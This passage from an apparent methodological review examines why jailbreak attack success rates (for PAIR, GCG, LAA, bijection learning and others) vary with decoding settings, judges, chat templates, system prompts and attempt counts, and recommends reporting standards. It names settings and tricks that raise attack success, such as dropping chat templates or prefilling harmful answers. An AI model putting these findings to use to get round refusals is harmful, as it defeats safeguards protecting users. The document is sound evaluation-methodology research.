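Saving the tokens doesn't make the model's arithmetic repeatable. The toolbox's developers acknowledge that results may still vary with hardware and batch size, even with every random seed fixed. Serving software can remove some of this variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, which otherwise gives varying results even at temperature 0.

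Neither remedy helps much with hosted models, where the provider controls the template, the numerical format and the batching. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers, possibly because of differences in templates, quantization and serving software. A model's name and a temperature of 0 therefore don't fully identify what a researcher tested.

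## When two attack success rates can be compared

Suppose one paper reports that an attack succeeds on 80% of requests, and another paper reports 60% for a different attack on the same model. The obvious conclusion is that the first attack is stronger. The argument against drawing it has four steps:

1. A success rate depends on the configuration as well as on the attack and the model.
2. Papers use different configurations, or don't report which ones they used.
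3. The resulting differences are as large as the improvements that papers claim.
4. Rates from different papers therefore don't rank attacks or models.

In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues found that output length alone could change success rates by up to 30%, and they called comparisons across papers "effectively meaningless". Experiments on temperature, system prompts and chat templates also support the claim that measured success depends on the configuration. The size of the effect varies, and some attacks succeed almost every time on a weak model in any configuration.

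### How much papers differ

Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation setups in ten papers on automated attacks. The PAIR and TAP papers shared a setup, and the AutoDAN paper used GCG's setup and one other. A setup includes the requests and the judge, so the count doesn't show how many papers differed in decoding settings. The temperatures that Park and colleagues list for LAA (1.0), AutoDAN (0.7) and PAIR (0) are more direct evidence for step 2.

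Beyer and colleagues describe greedy decoding as the dominant choice in this field, so two papers may well share a temperature, but they may still count successes differently. Some methods collect answers until one succeeds or the budget runs out, while others test one finished prompt once. Beyer and colleagues criticize the literature for not clearly separating the two. Chouldechova and colleagues often found the definition of the success rate ambiguous and the code for calculating it missing.

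Shared benchmarks have only partly solved the problem. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, compares its own evaluation with 11 earlier projects that tested several target models. According to the review, only four of the 11 at least partly used the same decoding settings across models.

### How large the differences are

Step 3 depends on the size of the claimed improvement. One role prompt raised LAA's success rate by 56 points, which is more than almost any claimed improvement, but that is an extreme case. Changes of 10 or 20 points are more common and are enough to cast doubt on an improvement of similar size.

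The attack's own settings add to the uncertainty. Papers often compare a new attack with a single configuration of an older one, as Maple and colleagues point out. They ran nine variants of PAIR on Mistral 7B. The average success rate was 39.7%, and the best was 69%. A new attack with a 60% success rate would beat every variant except the best. The spread was wider for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the model a code within the prompt. The best of its 36 variants reached 81%, but the average was 15.9%. An attacker wouldn't choose a variant at random, so the average understates the threat. But a researcher who tries only one variant as a baseline could easily make the older attack look much weaker than it is.

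Few papers check whether an improvement could be due to chance. Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, examined 40 papers on safety evaluation and found that only 10% analysed their success rates with statistical methods. They count simple accuracy measures such as F1 as statistical methods, so the share of papers that tested for chance is probably lower. If two papers each use a separate sample of 50 requests, success rates near 50% have to differ by about 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

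Published rates can be reproduced fairly closely when the settings match. *Jailbreak Foundry* tested 30 rebuilt attacks using each original paper's model, requests, judge and attack settings as far as possible. The new rates averaged 0.26 percentage points above the published ones, with individual differences from −16 to +20. That average slightly overstates the agreement, because an attack got an extra round of repairs only if it fell more than 10 points short of its published rate. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Mismatched settings therefore seem to be a bigger problem than irreproducible results, but gaps of that size are still enough to make a five-point lead uncertain.

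### The same quantity, validly measured

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates and explain them with an imaginary medical trial. In the trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. To call the new treatment better, researchers have to infer something about other patients, and three-year survival has to be a sensible measure of "better". If they had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the survival rates would not be comparable at any sample size, because they would measure different things.

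An attack success rate is an estimate of an underlying probability. Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability with a threat model, which specifies what counts as success, which harmful requests matter and under what conditions the attacker works. A comparison of two rates is meaningful when it meets their two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that comparing the underlying probabilities makes sense as a test of the claim. The second, measurement validity, requires that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its probability.

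The comparison of 392 answers per request with a single GCG answer fails the coherence condition. Smaller differences in counting cause the same problem. In Maple and colleagues' test on Mistral, PAIR with three rounds of rewriting succeeded on 53%, 55% or 69% of requests, depending on which of three instruction templates it used, but 88% of requests succeeded with at least one template. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates work on different requests. The extra attempts alone could explain the increase, since three independent attempts with those success rates would reach 93% if all requests were equally hard. Either way, the 69% measures success with the best single template, while the 88% measures success with any of the three.

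Two attack success rates can sometimes be compared even if they were measured under different configurations. An operator who wants to know whether a safety prompt helps has to change the system prompt and keep everything else fixed. A customer who wants to know which of two hosted services is easier to jailbreak needs each service tested in its own configuration. But the claim in the opening example is about the attacks alone, so comparing 80% with 60% doesn't support it if the two papers also used different temperatures or output caps.

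Judge errors can violate the validity condition even if everything else matches. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

$$t\,\alpha + f\,(1-\alpha)$$

If the judge has the same error rates for attacks A and B, the expected gap between their measured success rates is $(t-f)(\alpha_A-\alpha_B)$, where $\alpha_A$ and $\alpha_B$ are the true success rates, $t$ is the fraction of harmful answers the judge flags, and $f$ is the fraction of harmless answers it flags. If $t>f$, the judge's errors shrink the expected gap but don't change which attack has the higher expected rate.

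If a judge's error rates differ between two models, the models' measured success rates can differ even when their true rates are equal. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from one model, but 90% and 30% from the other.

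Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report by LAA's inventors that their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Naming the judge isn't enough to identify the measurement, because Hong and colleagues found that HarmBench's classifier could change its verdict on the same answer when given a different description of the harmful behaviour. They also warn that some low success rates reflect a model's inability to carry out a disguised request rather than a safeguard.

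### Do rankings survive?

Configuration might change the rates but leave the order of attacks alone. Monteuuis and colleagues report evidence for this in *The Great Pretender*. They tested Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, an attack that escalates its requests over several turns. The target models were five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two versions of the safety classifier Llama Guard served as judges. The experiments covered 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, with five random seeds:

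| Change | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|
| Target model's temperature from 0 to 1 | At most 18 points, in no consistent direction |
| Judge's temperature from 0 to 1 | Fall of 15 to 54 points |
| Harmful verdicts required for a success, from one to ten | Fall of 12 to 24 points |
| Harmful verdicts required while building the attack, from one to ten | Rise of 12 to 30 points |
| Random seed | Usually at most 20 points, but up to 50 for Best-of-N with the larger judge |

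The effects were often large, but PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N. PAIR's success rate, for instance, fell from 96% to 80% when a success required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that comparisons are robust to the target model's temperature and that papers don't need to report it.

That conclusion is hard to assess because the paper is inconsistent about the size of its test. The main text refers to a set of 10 prompts, while the appendix calculates confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. The smaller design is more plausible, because JailbreakBench, the source of the prompts, has only 100 harmful requests, and most of the published rates are multiples of two percentage points, as 10 prompts with five seeds would give. Chance could produce an 18-point difference between two rates near 50% with 50 independent runs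 per setting, but almost certainly not with 5,000. The seeds also reuse the same prompts, so 50 runs provide less information than 50 separate requests would.

The paper also contradicts itself about the judge's temperature. According to the introduction, raising it inflates single-trial success by up to 54 points, but according to the results section, it lowers success by up to 54 points. The detailed figures support the results section. Crescendo's success rate fell from 86% to 32% when a success required ten harmful verdicts, as one would expect, since a noisy judge seldom gives the same verdict ten times in a row.

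These trials also probably don't measure how reliably a jailbreak works. With the judge at temperature 0, requiring all ten verdicts to be harmful instead of just one made no difference in any combination. If the target model had sampled a new answer for each trial, some prompts would probably have succeeded on one trial and failed on another. So the ten trials look like ten verdicts on the same answer, which test the judge's consistency. Monteuuis and colleagues also note that GCG might behave differently from the attacks they tested.

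Even a perfectly stable ranking wouldn't justify comparing rates across papers. Suppose two attacks have these success rates under a lenient rule that needs one harmful verdict and a strict rule that needs ten:

| Attack | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% |
| B | 80% | 60% |

Attack A leads attack B by 10 points under either rule, 70% to 60% under the strict one and 90% to 80% under the lenient one. But if one paper tests A with the strict rule and another tests B with the lenient one, B appears to lead by 80% to 70%. Stable rankings support comparisons within a single paper, where every attack is tested under the same conditions. Monteuuis and colleagues call comparisons between papers invalid if the papers required different numbers of verdicts.

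### When rankings reverse

Rankings can also change within a study. The translation attack that fell from best to worst when the judge changed comes from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), in which Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier and a Qwen3 model. The average success rates across their three target models were:

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
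|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation also ranked first with the trained classifier. Persuasion ranked seventh by refusal phrases but first with the Qwen3 judge. The classifier rejected every DeepInception answer but accepted far more translated answers than Qwen3 did, so no judge was consistently stricter than the others. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.46, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse.

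This doesn't directly contradict *The Great Pretender*, which compared two sizes of the same classifier. Nguyen and colleagues compared different kinds of judge, some of which score whether the model avoided refusing, while others score whether its response was useful. A ranking may stay the same when the same measurement is noisier but change when the judge measures something different.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed a ranking by changing the number of attempts. In the original test on Vicuna, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests. Rewriting, in which the target model rephrases the request, ran five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When DeepInception got five answers and rewriting ran only one search of up to five rounds, the rates were 66% and 16%. If all requests were equally hard, five independent searches with a 16% success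 rate each would together succeed on 58% of requests, so the extra searches could account for most of rewriting's original lead.

Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, claimed no statistical significance, and had not validated the Qwen3 judge, which also helped build the PAIR and persuasion attacks. The attacks in the table had different numbers of attempts, so no column ranks them fairly. Their exact positions are therefore uncertain, but a few disputed answers could not explain a fall from 96.0% to 2.7%.

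### Why no correction factor works

If moving from one configuration to another changed every attack's success rate in the same way, researchers could correct for the difference. To see what this would require, write the success rate $r$ of attack $A$ in configuration $\phi$ as

$$g(r_{A,\phi}) = a_A + b_\phi + c_{A,\phi}$$

Here $g$ converts the rate to a convenient scale, such as log-odds, $a_A$ is the strength of the attack, and $b_\phi$ is the configuration's effect on all attacks. The last term, $c_{A,\phi}$, is an interaction, the part of the configuration's effect that is specific to one attack. If the interactions are zero, the attacks rank the same in every configuration, and knowing $b_\phi$ is enough to correct a published rate. Otherwise, each attack needs its own correction, which requires running that attack in the other configuration.

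In Park and colleagues' data, the effect of a personality depends heavily on the attack and the model. Giving Llama 2 7B a conscientious personality multiplied LAA's success rate by 29 and left AutoDAN's unchanged, which moved LAA from behind AutoDAN to well ahead of it. No single multiplier could therefore convert the default rates into the rates with that personality. The order of models can change too. By default, LAA did slightly better on Llama 3.1 8B than on Llama 3 8B, but with the extraverted personality it succeeded 38% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 80% on Llama 3 8B.

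A shared baseline doesn't fully solve this problem. GCG appears in six of the ten papers that Mazeika and colleagues surveyed. Suppose a new attack beats GCG by 20 points in one paper, and a different attack beats it by 10 in another. Concluding that the first attack is stronger again assumes that there are no interactions. It also assumes that GCG was run equally well in both papers. A missing space token alone lowered GCG's success rate by 28 points on Llama 2 7B, so part of the 20-point lead could come from a badly configured baseline.

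### Large effects and single successes

A large enough difference can remain despite many of these problems. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, Vicuna has the highest average success rate over the eight attacks, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2, and this order is the same with all three judges. With the Qwen3 judge, the averages are 47%, 23% and 10%. The cause of the gaps is uncertain because the three models didn't all have the same decoding settings.

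A large gap between two success rates doesn't make them comparable if they measure different things. The generation-settings attack led GCG by 58 points, more than twice Vicuna's lead over Qwen3, but the 58-point gap didn't establish which attack was stronger. Readers comparing two papers should therefore check how each one counts successes before they consider the size of the gap.

Some conclusions don't require comparing success rates. If a person reads an answer and confirms that it is harmful, the model can produce such an answer in that configuration, whatever the success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt attacks that serve as this kind of "existence proof" from their criticism. Such proof is often all a developer needs to start fixing a weakness.

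## Which settings an evaluation should use and report

An attack success rate describes the danger from a particular attacker only if the test uses settings that this attacker would face or could choose. Someone who runs an open-weight model can choose every setting, a customer of a hosted model's API can choose some, and a user of a chat application can choose almost none.

### Who controls each setting

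| Setting | Person running open weights | API customer, newest hosted models | Chat application user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-k, top-p | Yes | Mostly no | No |
| System prompt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output cap | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat template | Yes | No | No |
| Opening text in the model's turn | Yes | Often no | No |
| Number of attempts | Yes | Yes | Yes, within usage limits |

Some recent models no longer let customers set the sampling parameters in the first row. As of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that return an error. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). As of the same date, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists temperature and top-p as available only when the model's reasoning is switched off. Reasoning can't be switched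 off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers can't set either parameter on them.

Google tells developers to remove the same parameters for two of its Flash models. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* explains that the service ignores the values if a developer sets them anyway. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same happens with Claude Sonnet 5 on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. In either case, a researcher who requests temperature 0 gets no warning and could publish a setting that never took effect.

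Providers have also restricted prefilled text in the model's turn, which Qi and colleagues used to start a harmful answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6, 5 and 5.5 reject it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models accept it. Google tells developers to remove it when using the same two Flash models.

API customers still write the system prompt. In Microsoft's sample code for GPT-5, for example, the customer fills in a "developer" message. Since 3 December 2026, customers have also been able to change the system instructions of Gemini 4 models partway through a conversation, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A paper that tests this feature needs to report both the text of the instructions and when they changed.

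A hosted service may include safeguards outside the model. OpenAI runs classifiers on GPT-5.6's output as the model generates it, and they can block an answer or pause it for several seconds. Anthropic offers an optional fallback that retries some declined requests, including those about cyberattacks, on Claude Sonnet 5. With the fallback on, a harmful answer in a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5 could come from the older model. Customers can't see some details, such as the chat template, so outsiders depend on what the developer publishes, for example in a new model's system card.

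### One standard for everyone

There is a strong case for using the same settings throughout when comparing how well attacks work or how reliably models refuse. HarmBench prescribes greedy decoding and 512 tokens, and JailbreakBench also fixes the system prompts and chat templates. Fixed settings prevent attack inventors and model developers from choosing ones that favor their own work. Greedy decoding also removes nearly all the randomness from the answers, so one answer per request is enough.

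Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for standardisation in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, citing the history of adversarial robustness, the study of how well models withstand inputs designed to make them fail. They argue that over the past decade, researchers in that field optimised target metrics and neglected rigorous standard tests. Many defences looked effective until later evaluations showed they were flawed.

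*Jailbreak Foundry* compares 30 attacks under a common protocol. Its software rebuilds each attack from its paper, using one AI agent to plan the implementation, another to write the code and a third to check it. The researchers first tested each rebuilt attack in its original setting, then ran all 30 on ten models with the same AdvBench requests and the same GPT-4o judge. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5, 29.5% on GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

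These averages hide large differences between attacks. Half of the 30 attacks never succeeded on gpt-oss-120b, but one succeeded on 82% of requests. The best type of attack also depended on the model. On GPT-5.1, attacks that sample many candidate prompts averaged 50.9% success, and attacks that revise a prompt in response to the model's answers averaged 26.8%. On GPT-4, sampling attacks averaged 45.0% and revision attacks averaged 71.5%.

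The protocol left each attack at its default parameters, so some attacks had more attempts per request than others. This makes its comparison between models more reliable than its comparison between attacks.

A fixed standard can also be unrepresentative. Requiring greedy decoding would make LAA look almost harmless on Llama 2 7B, although the attack succeeds much more often at temperature 1. If the standard required a safety prompt, it would hide the difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3 that Xu and colleagues found with an empty prompt.

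Some standards no longer fit the newest models. To set the temperature on GPT-6.1 Terra, a researcher has to switch off reasoning, which is on by default, and would then be testing an unusual configuration. The 512-token cap leaves less room for the answer on Claude Sonnet 5.5, because the model reasons by default and its reasoning counts towards the cap. The same text also takes about 30% more tokens than on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so 512 tokens hold about as much text as 394 did on the older model.

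### The settings people actually use

An operator who wants to know how often customers will get harmful answers should test the product as customers receive it, with its system prompt, sampling settings and safeguards. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer and colleagues criticise tests that use only greedy decoding and recommend several samples per request under deployment conditions.

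A single greedy answer can't distinguish a request that the model always refuses from one that it answers harmfully in 10% of samples. Ten sampled answers to the second request would include at least one harmful answer about 65% of the time.

Beyer and colleagues also list ignoring excessive refusals among the common problems. A strict system prompt can lower attack success but also make the model refuse harmless requests, as Llama 2's original prompt did. A test of a deployed product should therefore also measure how often it refuses harmless requests under the same settings.

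The main weakness of this approach is that the result applies to only one deployment. The jailbreak success rate measured on the online shop is weak evidence about the rate for a tutoring service that runs the same model with another prompt. A hosted product may also change before anyone can repeat the test. Open-weight models have no single deployment to match, and the people most likely to misuse them are free to ignore the developer's recommended settings.

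When a hosted model rejects sampling parameters, outside researchers have to use the provider's settings. They then need to collect several answers to the same prompt to find out how much the outcomes vary.

### The worst case

Attackers can choose the settings that work best for them, so a developer deciding whether to release weights needs to know how often the model fails under those settings. An average over ordinary settings would understate the risk if one easily available setting removed most refusals.

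Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5 of 100 requests at its default settings and to 60 at the worst of 20 settings. The evaluator collected one answer per request in each setting. Which figure applies depends on what the worst setting changes:

- If it is an unusual system prompt, someone with the weights can use it, and so can an API customer. A customer of the online shop can't.
- If it is a high temperature, someone with the weights can use it, but a customer of a hosted service that rejects temperature can't.
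- If it is a missing chat template, only someone with control over the software that runs the model can use it.

Picking the highest of 20 results also tends to overstate the success rate, because some results are high by chance. If the true rate were 5% in every setting and each result came from a separate sample of 100 requests, the highest of the 20 would typically be about 9%, and it would be 10% or more in 44% of such experiments. Chance could therefore explain a rise from 5% to 10%, but not one from 5% to 60%. An evaluator can avoid this bias by finding the setting with the highest success rate on half of the requests, then measuring that setting's rate on the other half.

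Given only the two published figures, the average across all 20 settings could be anywhere from 3.25% to 57.25%, and the share of requests that succeed in at least one setting could be from 60% to 100%.

An attacker who tries all 20 settings also gets 20 answers per request. If each answer at the default settings had an independent 5% chance of being harmful on every request, 20 answers at those settings would include at least one harmful answer for about 64% of requests. A combined rate of 64% across the 20 settings would therefore show no benefit from changing the settings. Repeated attempts do not inflate the 60% rate at the worst setting, because it comes from a single answer per request.

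A worst-case jailbreak rate is only the highest rate among the settings tested. Another laboratory might find a higher rate on the same model by testing more settings, so evaluators should list the ones they tried. The worst-case rate is also a poor estimate of everyday risk, since the worst setting may be one that few operators use.

### Best, average and combined success

Maple and colleagues proposed two measures in May 2026 that make some of these unknowns visible. They designed them for the variants of an attack, such as PAIR with different instructions, but the same calculations work for variants of the target's configuration. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) expresses how far the best result lies above the average:

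$$\mathrm{VSM}=\frac{\text{best success rate}-\text{mean success rate}}{\text{best success rate}}$$

A value of 0 means that every variant has the same success rate. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests for which at least one variant succeeds:

$$\mathrm{UC}=\frac{\left|\bigcup_{v\in V} S(v)\right|}{|P|}$$

Here $V$ is the set of variants, $S(v)$ is the set of requests on which variant $v$ succeeds, and $P$ is the set of all requests.

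In an example with ten requests and three variants, variant A succeeds on requests 1 to 6, B on 5 to 7 and C on 7 to 9. The success rates are 60%, 30% and 30%, with a mean of 40%, so VSM is $(60-40)/60 = 0.33$. At least one variant succeeds on nine of the ten requests, so UC is 90%. If B and C had both succeeded only on requests 1 to 3, VSM would still be 0.33, but UC would fall to 60%.

In the example with 20 settings, VSM would be 0.87 if 19 of them had a 5% success rate, and 0.05 if 19 had a 60% success rate. The State Sensitivity Indicator that Park and colleagues proposed for system prompts uses the standard deviation instead, so it measures spread in both directions.

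Maple and colleagues point out that an attacker can combine variants and may then succeed on more requests than with the best variant alone, so the best success rate may understate what an attacker can do. Tables of success rates for separate variants don't reveal this because they don't show which requests each variant succeeded on. Measuring the combined success rate takes little extra work when researchers have already run the variants to find the best one.

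They tested bijection learning, the attack that teaches a model a code, with 36 variants on three models. As a rough comparison, the last column below gives the coverage to expect from 36 independent answers if every answer to every request succeeded at the mean rate.

| Target model | Best | Mean | VSM | UC | Expected from 36 equal attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% | 93% |
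| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% | 63% |

Repetition alone could produce coverage this high, so the results don't show that different variants work on different requests. Real requests vary in difficulty, which would lower the values in the last column. A proper baseline would take 36 answers with the best variant and compare the best-of-36 rate with UC. Maple and colleagues didn't run that comparison or report the target models' temperature, which affects how much coverage repetition could add.

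VSM depends heavily on which variants researchers include. One parameter of bijection learning is the number of letters the code leaves unchanged. On all three models, the best variant left all 26 letters unchanged, so it encoded nothing. Keeping only the six such variants on Mistral raises the mean to 65.7% and lowers VSM from 0.803 to 0.19. Adding variants that never work would raise VSM again without changing the attacker's best option.

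For the same reason, the mean is hard to interpret as a level of danger. An attack with a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 has a mean of 16%. Another with a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2 has a mean of 40%, but an attacker who knows the best variant would still choose the first attack. When the variants are deployment settings, a mean weighted by how often people use each setting would be more informative. UC is the more useful of the two measures, provided the evaluator also reports the total number of answers per request.

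### What to report

The three policies need different experiments but can share much of the same data. If researchers publish the numbers of harmful and total answers for each request in each setting, readers can calculate the single-response, best-of-K and all-of-k rates. To calculate UC, readers also need each request to have the same identifier in every setting.

Researchers disagree about whether a paper must report the target model's temperature. *The Great Pretender* concludes that it needn't, because the ranking of attacks stayed the same when the temperature changed. Beyer and colleagues' objection to greedy-only testing suggests that it should. Even if the rankings are stable, a reader who wants to use the success rate itself needs the temperature, and reporting it takes only one line. If a hosted model doesn't accept a temperature, the paper should say that the provider controls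 it.

Written descriptions often leave out details that affect the results, so researchers should also release their code. *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt five attacks twice, first from the papers alone and then with the official code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For another attack, the rebuilt version stayed 16 points below the published rate even after a further round of repairs. The researchers think the remaining gap probably comes from details such as message formatting and default token limits.

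For hosted models, a paper should also give the exact model name, the provider, the date, the reasoning effort and any fallback to another model. These details identify the system tested, even where nobody has measured their effect on attack success. Reasoning effort should be reported together with the model name because Anthropic recalibrated its levels between Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5, so the same level produces a different amount of reasoning in each.

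Batch size can stay off a minimum list. In Kadadekar's first experiment, it changed only about 0.16% of safety verdicts after manual correction. The items below have all made a larger difference in at least one experiment:

| What to report | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Answers per request, and how many must be harmful | GCG on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 32% of requests with one answer and 65% with 50 |
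| Judge, its instructions and its error rate | The translation attack scored 96.0% by refusal phrases and 2.7% with a Qwen3 judge |
| Full system prompt, including any default | LAA on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% in the default state to 86% with a creative writing role |
| Exact chat template | Plain requests to Llama 3 8B rose from 0.0% to 50.0% without control tokens |
| Temperature, top-k and top-p, or who controls them | LAA on Llama 2 7B rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1 |
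| Output cap, the part of the answer judged, and the treatment of unfinished answers | Output length changed success rates in HarmBench by up to 30% |
| Numerical precision and quantization method | The share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers not rated safe rose from 6.9% to 15.6% with one 4-bit method |
| Attack settings | PAIR on Mistral 7B ranged from 17% to 69% across nine variants |
| Attack code and software versions | A missing space token lowered GCG's success on Llama 2 7B from 91% to 63% |
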